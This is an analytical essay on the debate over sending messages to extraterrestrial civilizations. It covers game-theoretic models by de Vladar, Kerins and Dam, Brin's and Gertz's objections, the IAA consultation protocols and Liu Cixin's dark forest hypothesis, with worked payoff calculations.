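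A more basic problem is that the rule does not maximise Earth's expected payoff. De Vladar divides the possible values of $q$ and $r$ into a region where sending beats listening and a region where it does not. He then chooses $F_B$ so that Earth's payoff, added up over each region, is the same in both.

If $q$ and $r$ are spread evenly, listening averages $(1+c)/2$ and sending averages $(\rho - c - e/2)/2$. For the values above, these averages are 1 and about $-150$. Sending has the higher average only if $\rho$ is greater than $1 + 2c + e/2$, which is roughly half the loss from exploitation.

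De Vladar's rule is nearly the opposite. It calls for some sending when $\rho$ is less than about $e/6$, where sending has a lower average result than silence, and none when $\rho$ is higher. If $\rho$ were 600 and $e$ were 1000, always sending would give the best average result, but his rule calls for silence. He calls it counter-intuitive to send less as the rewards grow. This happens because of how he balances the regions, which is no reason to think the advice is good.

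De Vladar's model also leaves out replies, because each side chooses once, without seeing the other's choice. He notes that a message might prompt a friendly civilization to start sending, and says that studying this would require a model in which the sides respond to each other. In such a model, a lone sender could gain under roughly the same condition as in the sum above: the chance of a reply, multiplied by its value, has to exceed the cost and the danger.

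### Mutual detectability

The Manchester astronomer Eamonn Kerins tried to escape the paradox by finding a difference between the civilizations. He started from the economist Thomas Schelling's idea that people who can't communicate can still coordinate if one option stands out to both. *Exoplanets and SETI* (2017) gives Schelling's example of two people looking for each other in a city, who do better to try a famous landmark than to wander at random. Cocconi and Morrison's choice of the hydrogen line was a guess of the same kind. Searchers usually use such "Schelling points" to choose where, when or at what frequency to look. Kerins's *Mutual detectability* (2020) also uses one to decide who should send.

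He proposes four laws:

- Mutuality: two civilizations are more likely to make contact if each has evidence that the other may exist.
- Symmetry: if both have the same type of evidence, each can judge how strong the other's is.
- Opportunity: both should rely on simple evidence that any searching civilization would recognise, even if one of them has something better.
- Superiority: the side with the better evidence of this shared kind has the "onus to transmit".

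His main example is the transit, the slight dimming of a star when a planet passes in front of it. Observers in a narrow band of sky can see Earth cross the Sun in this way. If we can also see their planet cross its star, the evidence is mutual. Kerins measures its strength by the amount of starlight the planet blocks over a year, relative to Earth:

$$\frac{S}{S_\oplus} = \frac{L_*}{L_\odot}\left(\frac{R_p}{R_\oplus}\right)^2\left(\frac{R_*}{R_\odot}\right)^{-2}\frac{t}{t_\oplus}\left(\frac{P}{1\text{ year}}\right)^{-1}$$

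Here $L_*$ and $R_*$ are the star's luminosity and radius, $R_p$ is the planet's radius, $t$ is how long a transit lasts, and $P$ is the length of the planet's year. The symbols $\odot$ and $\oplus$ mark the values for the Sun and Earth. Distance cancels because it is the same in both directions. Kerins leaves out telescope quality so that both sides can work out the same answer. If the ratio is above 1, we have better evidence of them than they have of us, and the onus to transmit first is on Earth.

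Kerins checked 74 known planets with temperatures close to Earth's. Only one, K2-155 d, lies in the band from which Earth's transits are visible. It is larger than Earth, orbits a dim red star about 200 light years away, and has a ratio of 3.3. By his fourth law, Earth should transmit to it, and the earliest reply would arrive about four centuries later.

For most planets he expects the onus to fall on the other side. On a planet with a temperature like Earth's, the inhabitants have the better evidence if

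$$\frac{R_p}{R_\oplus} \lesssim \left(\frac{L_*}{L_\odot}\right)^{-1/7}$$

For a star with 8 percent of the Sun's luminosity, this covers planets up to about 1.5 times Earth's radius. An Earth-sized planet there would have a signal about half as strong as Earth's. Stars less massive than the Sun are about ten times as common as more massive ones, and the smallest seem to have more planets of this type. Kerins therefore recommends that astronomers look for such planets and then listen for signals from them. He argues that Earth could stay silent towards them without contributing to the paradox.

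That conclusion depends heavily on red dwarfs, the smallest and dimmest stars. Kerins cites an estimate that the band contains about 100,000 stars of the Sun's type and the next dimmer type. By his figures for how many of these stars have a planet much like Earth, and how many of those planets would transit, only about ten should be suitable. Most of the thousand or more suitable planets he hopes for would have to orbit red dwarfs, and scientists disagree about whether such planets can sustain life.

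Transits also have a limited range. Kerins and others later applied the idea to microlensing, in which the gravity of a star and its planet briefly magnifies a more distant star behind them. Astronomers have used it to find planets 10,000 to 23,000 light years away, well beyond the usual range of transits. But *Earth through the looking glass* (Suphapolthaworn, Awiphan and colleagues, 2022) found that Earth is well hidden from this method. Observers at every sufficiently bright star in a catalogue of over a billion would together see Earth's microlensing signal only tens of times a year, and the event would not repeat for any one of them. Microlensing therefore gives distant civilizations little basis for agreeing on who should send.

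### Whether silence is unstable

Kerins claims that universal silence is an unstable equilibrium, because the two sides don't have equal reasons to transmit. In Physics World's *‘Mutual detectability’ will improve the search for extraterrestrial civilizations*, the astronomer Jason Wright calls Kerins's idea a "neat approach" that breaks the symmetry keeping everyone quiet. He says it should make searches more efficient if other species follow the same logic.

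Both sides may stay silent even when one has more reason to transmit than the other. In the calculation above, with a one percent chance of disaster, sending is worthwhile only if the chance of a reply exceeds 5.5 percent. If the better-informed side puts that chance at 4 percent and the other puts it at 2 percent, neither gains by sending, so silence is still an equilibrium. That changes only if better evidence raises one side's estimate above 5.5 percent. In de Vladar's one-shot game, even certainty that the other side exists would not make sending worthwhile, because a lone sender always loses.

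Kerins partly allows for this. He says that the better-informed side may still hold back out of fear, and that it is more likely to overcome its reluctance "other factors being equal". But this is a weaker claim than instability. His rule is most useful when both sides are willing to send but each would prefer the other to do it, because it settles which side should go first.

Another problem with Kerins's comparison is that a strong transit signal shows that a planet is easy to study, not that anyone lives there. K2-155 d scores above Earth partly because it is bigger. Yet any astronomers there with good enough telescopes could find signs of life in Earth's atmosphere, while we know of none in theirs. By that measure, they would have more reason to transmit than we do. Kerins accepts that other civilizations might choose a different measure, such as atmospheric chemistry, and that both sides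 or neither might then transmit.

Both models also treat each recipient separately, whereas a message to K2-155 d would continue past it to listeners we know nothing about. In *First Attack, Final Offensive*, Dam (2026) found that ten of sixteen game-theoretic treatments of whether to attack a newly discovered civilization made a similar simplification by assuming a known set of players.

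## Brin's objections and the dark forest argument for silence

Brin has argued since 2006 that, because nobody knows who might hear a message, a few astronomers should not take the risk of sending one on everyone's behalf. Despite his strong tone in the essay *Shouting At the Cosmos* (2006, with a 2013 addendum), he objects only to METI without consultation. He supports searching and wants more money for it. Before anyone transmits, he wants biologists, historians, ethicists and others to debate the dangers in public, and he accepts that they might decide to go ahead.

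Brin also says that none of the main dissenters has ever treated alien invasion as a serious likelihood. He insists only that harm across interstellar distances is physically possible, for example from a rocket that hits a planet at a tenth of the speed of light. At that speed, a one-tonne projectile would release about 100 megatons, twice the yield of the largest nuclear bomb ever tested and enough to devastate a region but not a planet. Matching the asteroid that killed the dinosaurs would take a projectile of about a million tonnes.

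### What older civilizations might know

Brin's best-known objection is that if older and wiser civilizations keep quiet, they may know something we don't. In Cato Unbound's *Trust Me, I Know Exactly What's Out There!*, he gives two leading explanations for why we don't hear from powerful civilizations, which are that they are absent or that they have a reason to hide. Even an occasional "ping" from one of them would show that the universe is at least somewhat safe, because the sender would be exposing its position.

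Silence is weaker evidence for the dark forest argument than it seems. Suppose someone initially assigns a 5 percent chance to a galaxy where hiding is prudent, 50 percent to a safe galaxy full of signals, and 45 percent to one that is empty or quiet for harmless reasons. If our searches would certainly have found the signals, the silence rules out the second possibility and raises the first from 5 to 10 percent. If the searches had only a one in ten chance of finding them, the first rises to 5.3 percent. The silence doesn't favour the first possibility over the third in either case, because it is equally likely under both.

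Brin's view of the searches supports the smaller figure, because he thinks today's telescopes would probably miss a ping. Bright, permanent beacons seem to be missing, but Brin cites an economic analysis showing that they would be a very expensive way to attract newcomers over millions of years, so expense would explain their absence just as well as fear does.

### Whether Zaitsev called the aliens cowards

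Brin also finds Zaitsev's view of silent civilizations awkward. In Cato Unbound, Brin writes that Zaitsev believes advanced aliens are altruistic and harmless, yet also "cowards" whom we, the newcomers, must coax into speaking.

Zaitsev's papers support only half of this. He thought other civilizations might be timid. He wrote of their METI-phobia in 2006, and in *Rationale for METI* he warned that civilizations which "hide and tremble" because of far-fetched fears will die out. In *The SETI Paradox* he plays down the danger and compares the aggressive aliens people fear to the evil empires of science fiction, but he does not call the silent civilizations altruistic. He wanted to reach civilizations "like our own", not vastly older ones. Brin also quotes him as defining $f_m$ by civilizations "sufficiently courageous" to transmit, but that phrase is missing from the definition in Zaitsev's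 editorial for the SETI League. Brin says that Russian SETI researchers in general believe advanced civilizations are automatically harmless, and he may be attributing that belief to Zaitsev.

Zaitsev's argument has a different problem. In 2011 he adopted the astronomer Nikolai Kardashev's idea that highly developed civilizations need to transmit, and added that those which isolate themselves risk extinction from apathy. If so, long-lived civilizations should mostly transmit, and their silence would suggest that few of them exist nearby rather than that they are all listening.

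### Risk imposed on everyone

Brin's remaining objection applies whatever the reason for the aliens' silence. He grants that humans, as descendants of sociable apes, might be more outgoing than most intelligent species. But he says an untested guess about alien courage doesn't justify risking the lives of all our descendants. A reply on behalf of the dissidents (Centauri Dreams, 2013) concedes that any one disaster may be improbable, but says nobody knows the odds "even within many orders of magnitude".

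Nobody knows the benefits of contact either, so we might lose something by staying silent. But a civilization that waits can still transmit later, while a message can't be recalled once it is sent. Zaitsev could answer that isolation is dangerous, but he gives no evidence that civilizations die of apathy. A few decades of discussion would also be a short delay.

John Gertz, a former chairman of the SETI Institute, goes further than Brin. In *Reviewing METI*, Gertz (2016) calls METI "unwise, unscientific, potentially catastrophic, and unethical". He wants regulations, national laws or treaties to govern it, and humanity to listen for decades, if not centuries, before sending messages. In a companion paper, *Post-Detection SETI Protocols & METI*, he also calls for regulating replies.

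Gertz's most original criticism is that no one has planned how to receive a reply, so senders risk a hostile response without being able to benefit from a friendly one. Anyone who sends a message to a star 29 light years away needs a receiver ready 58 years later, and must keep it pointed at the star for years in case the recipients take time to decide whether to answer. He calculates that a programme with four dedicated telescopes spaced around the globe could send about 80 messages in a century and be ready for at most 40 replies. This is a good objection to Vakoch, who hopes for a reply, but a weak one to Zaitsev, who wanted to tell others that they are not alone.

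Gertz also says that the chance of a bad outcome is somewhere between zero and 100 percent, and that we can know nothing more about it. That uncertainty alone supports neither silence nor sending. His case for waiting also depends on his point that a signal cannot be taken back.

### The consultation rule

The International Academy of Astronautics (IAA), a non-governmental body, adopted its first SETI protocol in 1989. It called for anyone who detected a signal not to reply before international consultations. A draft second protocol followed in 1995, and accounts of its scope differ. *SETI Post-Detection Protocols* (Garrett, Denning and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a text about replies. Brin, who helped write the protocols, says that the second also called for discussion before anyone sent an unprompted message. Zaitsev read it much the same way and complained that it would leave the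 decision to the United Nations General Assembly. The academy presented both texts to a UN committee in 2000. The UN "noted the report and filed it", according to *METI* (Benford, Benford and colleagues, 2017), a joint statement that Brin and Gertz also signed.

By Brin's account, the academy's SETI committee was revising the second protocol in 2006 when several members, including its chairman, Seth Shostak, demanded that the request for prior discussion be removed. The committee later ratified the change. Michael Michaud, a retired American diplomat who had led the drafting, and John Billingham, a former head of NASA's SETI programme, resigned in protest, and Brin also withdrew.

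Vakoch points out that the request failed to win a majority in three votes. Brin answers in Cato Unbound that it had been in the draft for more than ten years, and that METI supporters then packed the meetings where it was removed.

The current rules are in the International Academy of Astronautics' *Declaration of Principles Concerning the Conduct of the Search for Extraterrestrial Intelligence* (2026), dated 1 June. They have no legal force. Under the seventh principle, no one should reply to a confirmed detection until consultations through the UN and other representative bodies are complete. Announcing the declaration, the International Academy of Astronautics (2026) called a reply a decision that belongs to all of humanity. A footnote excludes messages sent before any detection, so astronomers may send those without consulting anyone.

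Gertz had argued that METI was already "explicitly forbidden", because a rule for replies must also apply before a detection. But the clause he quotes covers only responses, and the 2026 footnote rules out his reading.

### The charge of inconsistency

Zaitsev's serious point in joking about a search for extraterrestrial idiots is that if transmitting is reckless, people who listen are hoping that someone else will be reckless. Vakoch makes a milder complaint in his Cato Unbound essay, that passive SETI assumes older civilizations have taken on the burden of transmitting. Cortellesi goes further and argues that every argument against METI also applies to SETI, so nobody can coherently support one and reject the other.

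There is no inconsistency if older civilizations run less risk. One with colonies around several stars could lose a planet and survive. In the earlier condition for sending, $p\rho > c + he$, let the chance of a reply ($p$) be 5 percent, the value of contact ($\rho$) 200, the cost of sending ($c$) 1 and the chance of disaster ($h$) 1 percent. If Earth would lose 1,000 in a disaster ($e$), the expected benefit of sending is 10 and $c + he$ is 11, so Earth should keep quiet. If an older civilization would lose only 100, $c + he$ is 2, and it should send.

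This defence weakens Brin's point about what older civilizations might know. If they are hiding from something that threatens even them, they won't transmit and a search for their messages will fail, but if they are strong enough to be safe, fear doesn't explain their silence. Brin can reasonably say that he doesn't know which is true and that listening is a safe way to find out, but he can't rely heavily on both arguments at once.

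A listener may also hope only to overhear others, for example by picking up radar or traffic between a civilization's own colonies. This could work even if no one took the risk of deliberately signaling to other civilizations, though with present telescopes the source would have to be very close or emit much stronger signals than Earth does. People might also search for dangerous civilizations in order to hide from them, which is a consistent reason to listen without transmitting. Zaitsev mentioned this motive in 2007 but set it aside as exotic.

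Cortellesi's equivalence also overlooks what each activity commits other people to. *Geopolitical Implications of a Successful SETI Program* (2022), a response to the claim that SETI is as risky as METI, points out that a detection would normally leave time to deliberate before anyone replied. People who transmit have already chosen the first message and made themselves Earth's representatives.

The charge does hold against anyone who thinks deliberate transmission is reckless for every civilization, yet searches only for deliberate transmissions. Brin doesn't think that, since by his standard a civilization that debated the risks and then decided to transmit would have done nothing wrong.

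### Whether consultation would mean a permanent ban

Shostak fears that a worldwide consultation could only end in a decision against sending. Brin quotes him as saying that even a very unlikely disaster could be lethal, "and therefore there is no acceptable level of risk". The arithmetic gives him some support. With the values above, Earth should send only if the chance of disaster is below 0.9 percent. If the possible loss is a million instead of 1,000, the limit falls to 0.0009 percent, and no consultation could show that the danger is that small.

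Brin's model for consultation is the Asilomar conference of 1975, where biologists agreed on safety rules for genetic engineering after a voluntary pause of less than a year. The comparison is encouraging, but biologists could study the hazards in sealed laboratories, while people transmitting to other stars can't run a small trial first and would wait decades for any result. Brin adds that a ban could not last once private individuals own the powerful lasers he expects, though no consultation could bind those individuals either.

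Brin says he has deliberately not specified a forum, and he proposes no voting rule or deadline. Shostak's worry is therefore reasonable, especially given Gertz's willingness to wait for centuries. Zaitsev was closer to Brin on this than their quarrel suggests. In *Messaging to Extra-Terrestrial Intelligence*, he wrote that the question of transmitting required expertise beyond the academy's SETI group, and he proposed a METI institute whose work would include studying the dangers.

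### The dark forest

Brin's argument rests on our not knowing how dangerous the Galaxy is, while the dark forest hypothesis holds that it is deadly. The name comes from *The Dark Forest*, a 2008 novel by the Chinese science fiction writer Liu Cixin, in which a character derives the hypothesis from a few assumptions. The character assumes that every civilization puts its own survival first, and that civilizations keep growing while the matter in the universe is finite, which makes them potential rivals. Because of the distances between them, neither of two civilizations can establish that the other is peaceful, or that the other considers it peaceful, and so on without end. Technology can also advance suddenly, so a weak civilization may become strong before others can react.

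The character concludes that the safest policy is to destroy any civilization that reveals itself and stay hidden from the rest, like an armed hunter in a dark forest. He tests the idea by broadcasting the position of a distant star, which somebody then destroys.

Two of these assumptions support the argument less than they seem to. Gertz, who opposes METI, doubts that anyone would cross interstellar space for water or minerals, which are probably plentiful in every planetary system. Sudden technological growth also makes attacking riskier. If a civilization 100 light years away detects our signal and immediately launches a projectile at a tenth of the speed of light, the projectile will reach Earth 1,100 years after the signal left. If technology can advance suddenly in that time, the target may survive and retaliate.

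Zaitsev's paradox and the dark forest both predict a galaxy where civilizations listen but stay silent out of fear. Zaitsev thought this fear was mistaken and that one civilization could begin to correct it by transmitting, whereas in Liu's novel the fear is justified and a civilization that reveals itself is destroyed. We can't yet judge who is right from the results of Zaitsev's own messages. The stars he addressed between 1999 and 2003 are all at least 32 light years away, so neither a reply nor an attack from any of them could arrive before the 2060s.

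Under the dark forest hypothesis, civilizations should hide and strike first, but only the advice to hide bears directly on METI. A single aggressive civilization within range could make hiding sensible, even if thousands of others were friendly. Explaining the Great Silence requires much stronger assumptions, because every civilization would have to learn of the danger before it transmitted, or die soon afterwards.

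### Formal models

Most of the formal work concerns striking first. Dam describes a 2018 paper by Jebari and Olsson-Yaouzis that applies a two-player game from the Cold War to first contact. They argue that, without communication, the players may fall into a "Hobbesian trap", in which two sides that both prefer peace attack out of fear of each other.

To illustrate with invented payoffs, suppose each side gets 3 if both hold back and 0 if both attack. If only one attacks, it gets 2 and its victim loses 10. Peace is then the best outcome for both, and neither would gain by attacking alone. But holding back is the better choice only if the chance that the other side attacks is below 1 in 11. If that chance is 50%, attacking gives an average of 1 and holding back gives −3.5.

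Jebari and Asker (2024), whom Dam also discusses, suggest how civilizations could avoid this trap. If we found one civilization nearby, we should suspect that there are many more and that something has kept them from attacking one another. Both sides could then consider an attack unlikely, so fear would not drive either to strike first. The argument depends on something preventing attacks, but Jebari and Asker do not identify what it is.

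Dam's own paper of 2026 asks what happens when unobserved third parties may act. A civilization has located another and can strike it, collaborate with it or do neither, but can never be sure that no one else is nearby. Let $m$ be the extra survival time, in steps, that it expects from striking rather than doing neither if no third party acts. Let $a$ be its chance of surviving a step in which nobody attacks, and $n$ the number of later steps it considers. Striking remains the better choice under every belief about third parties only if the probability $w$ that one of them acts satisfies

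$$w \le \frac{m}{m + a(n-1)}$$

Dam's example favours striking, because the neighbour is certain to attack at every later step. Its attacks succeed 99 percent of the time, a strike against it succeeds 90 percent of the time, and $a$ is 0.9. Over two later steps, the civilization can expect to last 2.63 steps if it strikes and 1.91 if it does neither. The difference, 0.72, gives a threshold of 0.445.

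| Later steps | Threshold | Threshold if third parties never help |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.445 | 0.471 |
| 6 | 0.398 | 0.473 |
| 200 | 0.039 | 0.474 |

The steep fall in the middle column comes entirely from the possibility of help. Over 200 steps, a powerful protector that helps only those who refrain from striking could add up to 179 steps, while striking adds about seven. Without helpers, the threshold stays just below one half. Even above the threshold, some beliefs about third parties would still favour a strike. Dam doesn't recommend either choice, and shows only that facts about one neighbour aren't enough to decide whether to strike.

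One of Dam's constructions shows that exposure isn't always worse than concealment. A strong attacker has already located a civilization and has one attack to make. If the civilization strikes its neighbour, it also reveals itself to a weak attacker, which attacks first and will probably fail. The strong attacker is now less sure of finding its target alive, so it attacks someone else. With Dam's numbers, the civilization's expected survival rises from 1.97 to 4.87 of seven steps. This works only if the strong attacker's alternative target is almost exactly as attractive, so it's hardly a reason to transmit.

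Dam cites several other models from 2026. Tan analyses concealment, pre-emptive attack and credible contact as a Bayesian game with a fixed set of players, in which each side acts on probabilities about what it can't observe. Ou proves that a strike becomes less rewarding as the number of third parties who might see it grows. Navarro and Pereau treat the strike as a volunteer's dilemma, in which every civilisation wants the target destroyed but would rather another civilisation did it.

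That reluctance would not protect Earth very well. In the standard volunteer's dilemma, if a hunter loses a fifth as much by striking as it gains from the target's removal, the chance that nobody strikes is 4 percent with two hunters. That chance rises with more hunters, but never above 20 percent.
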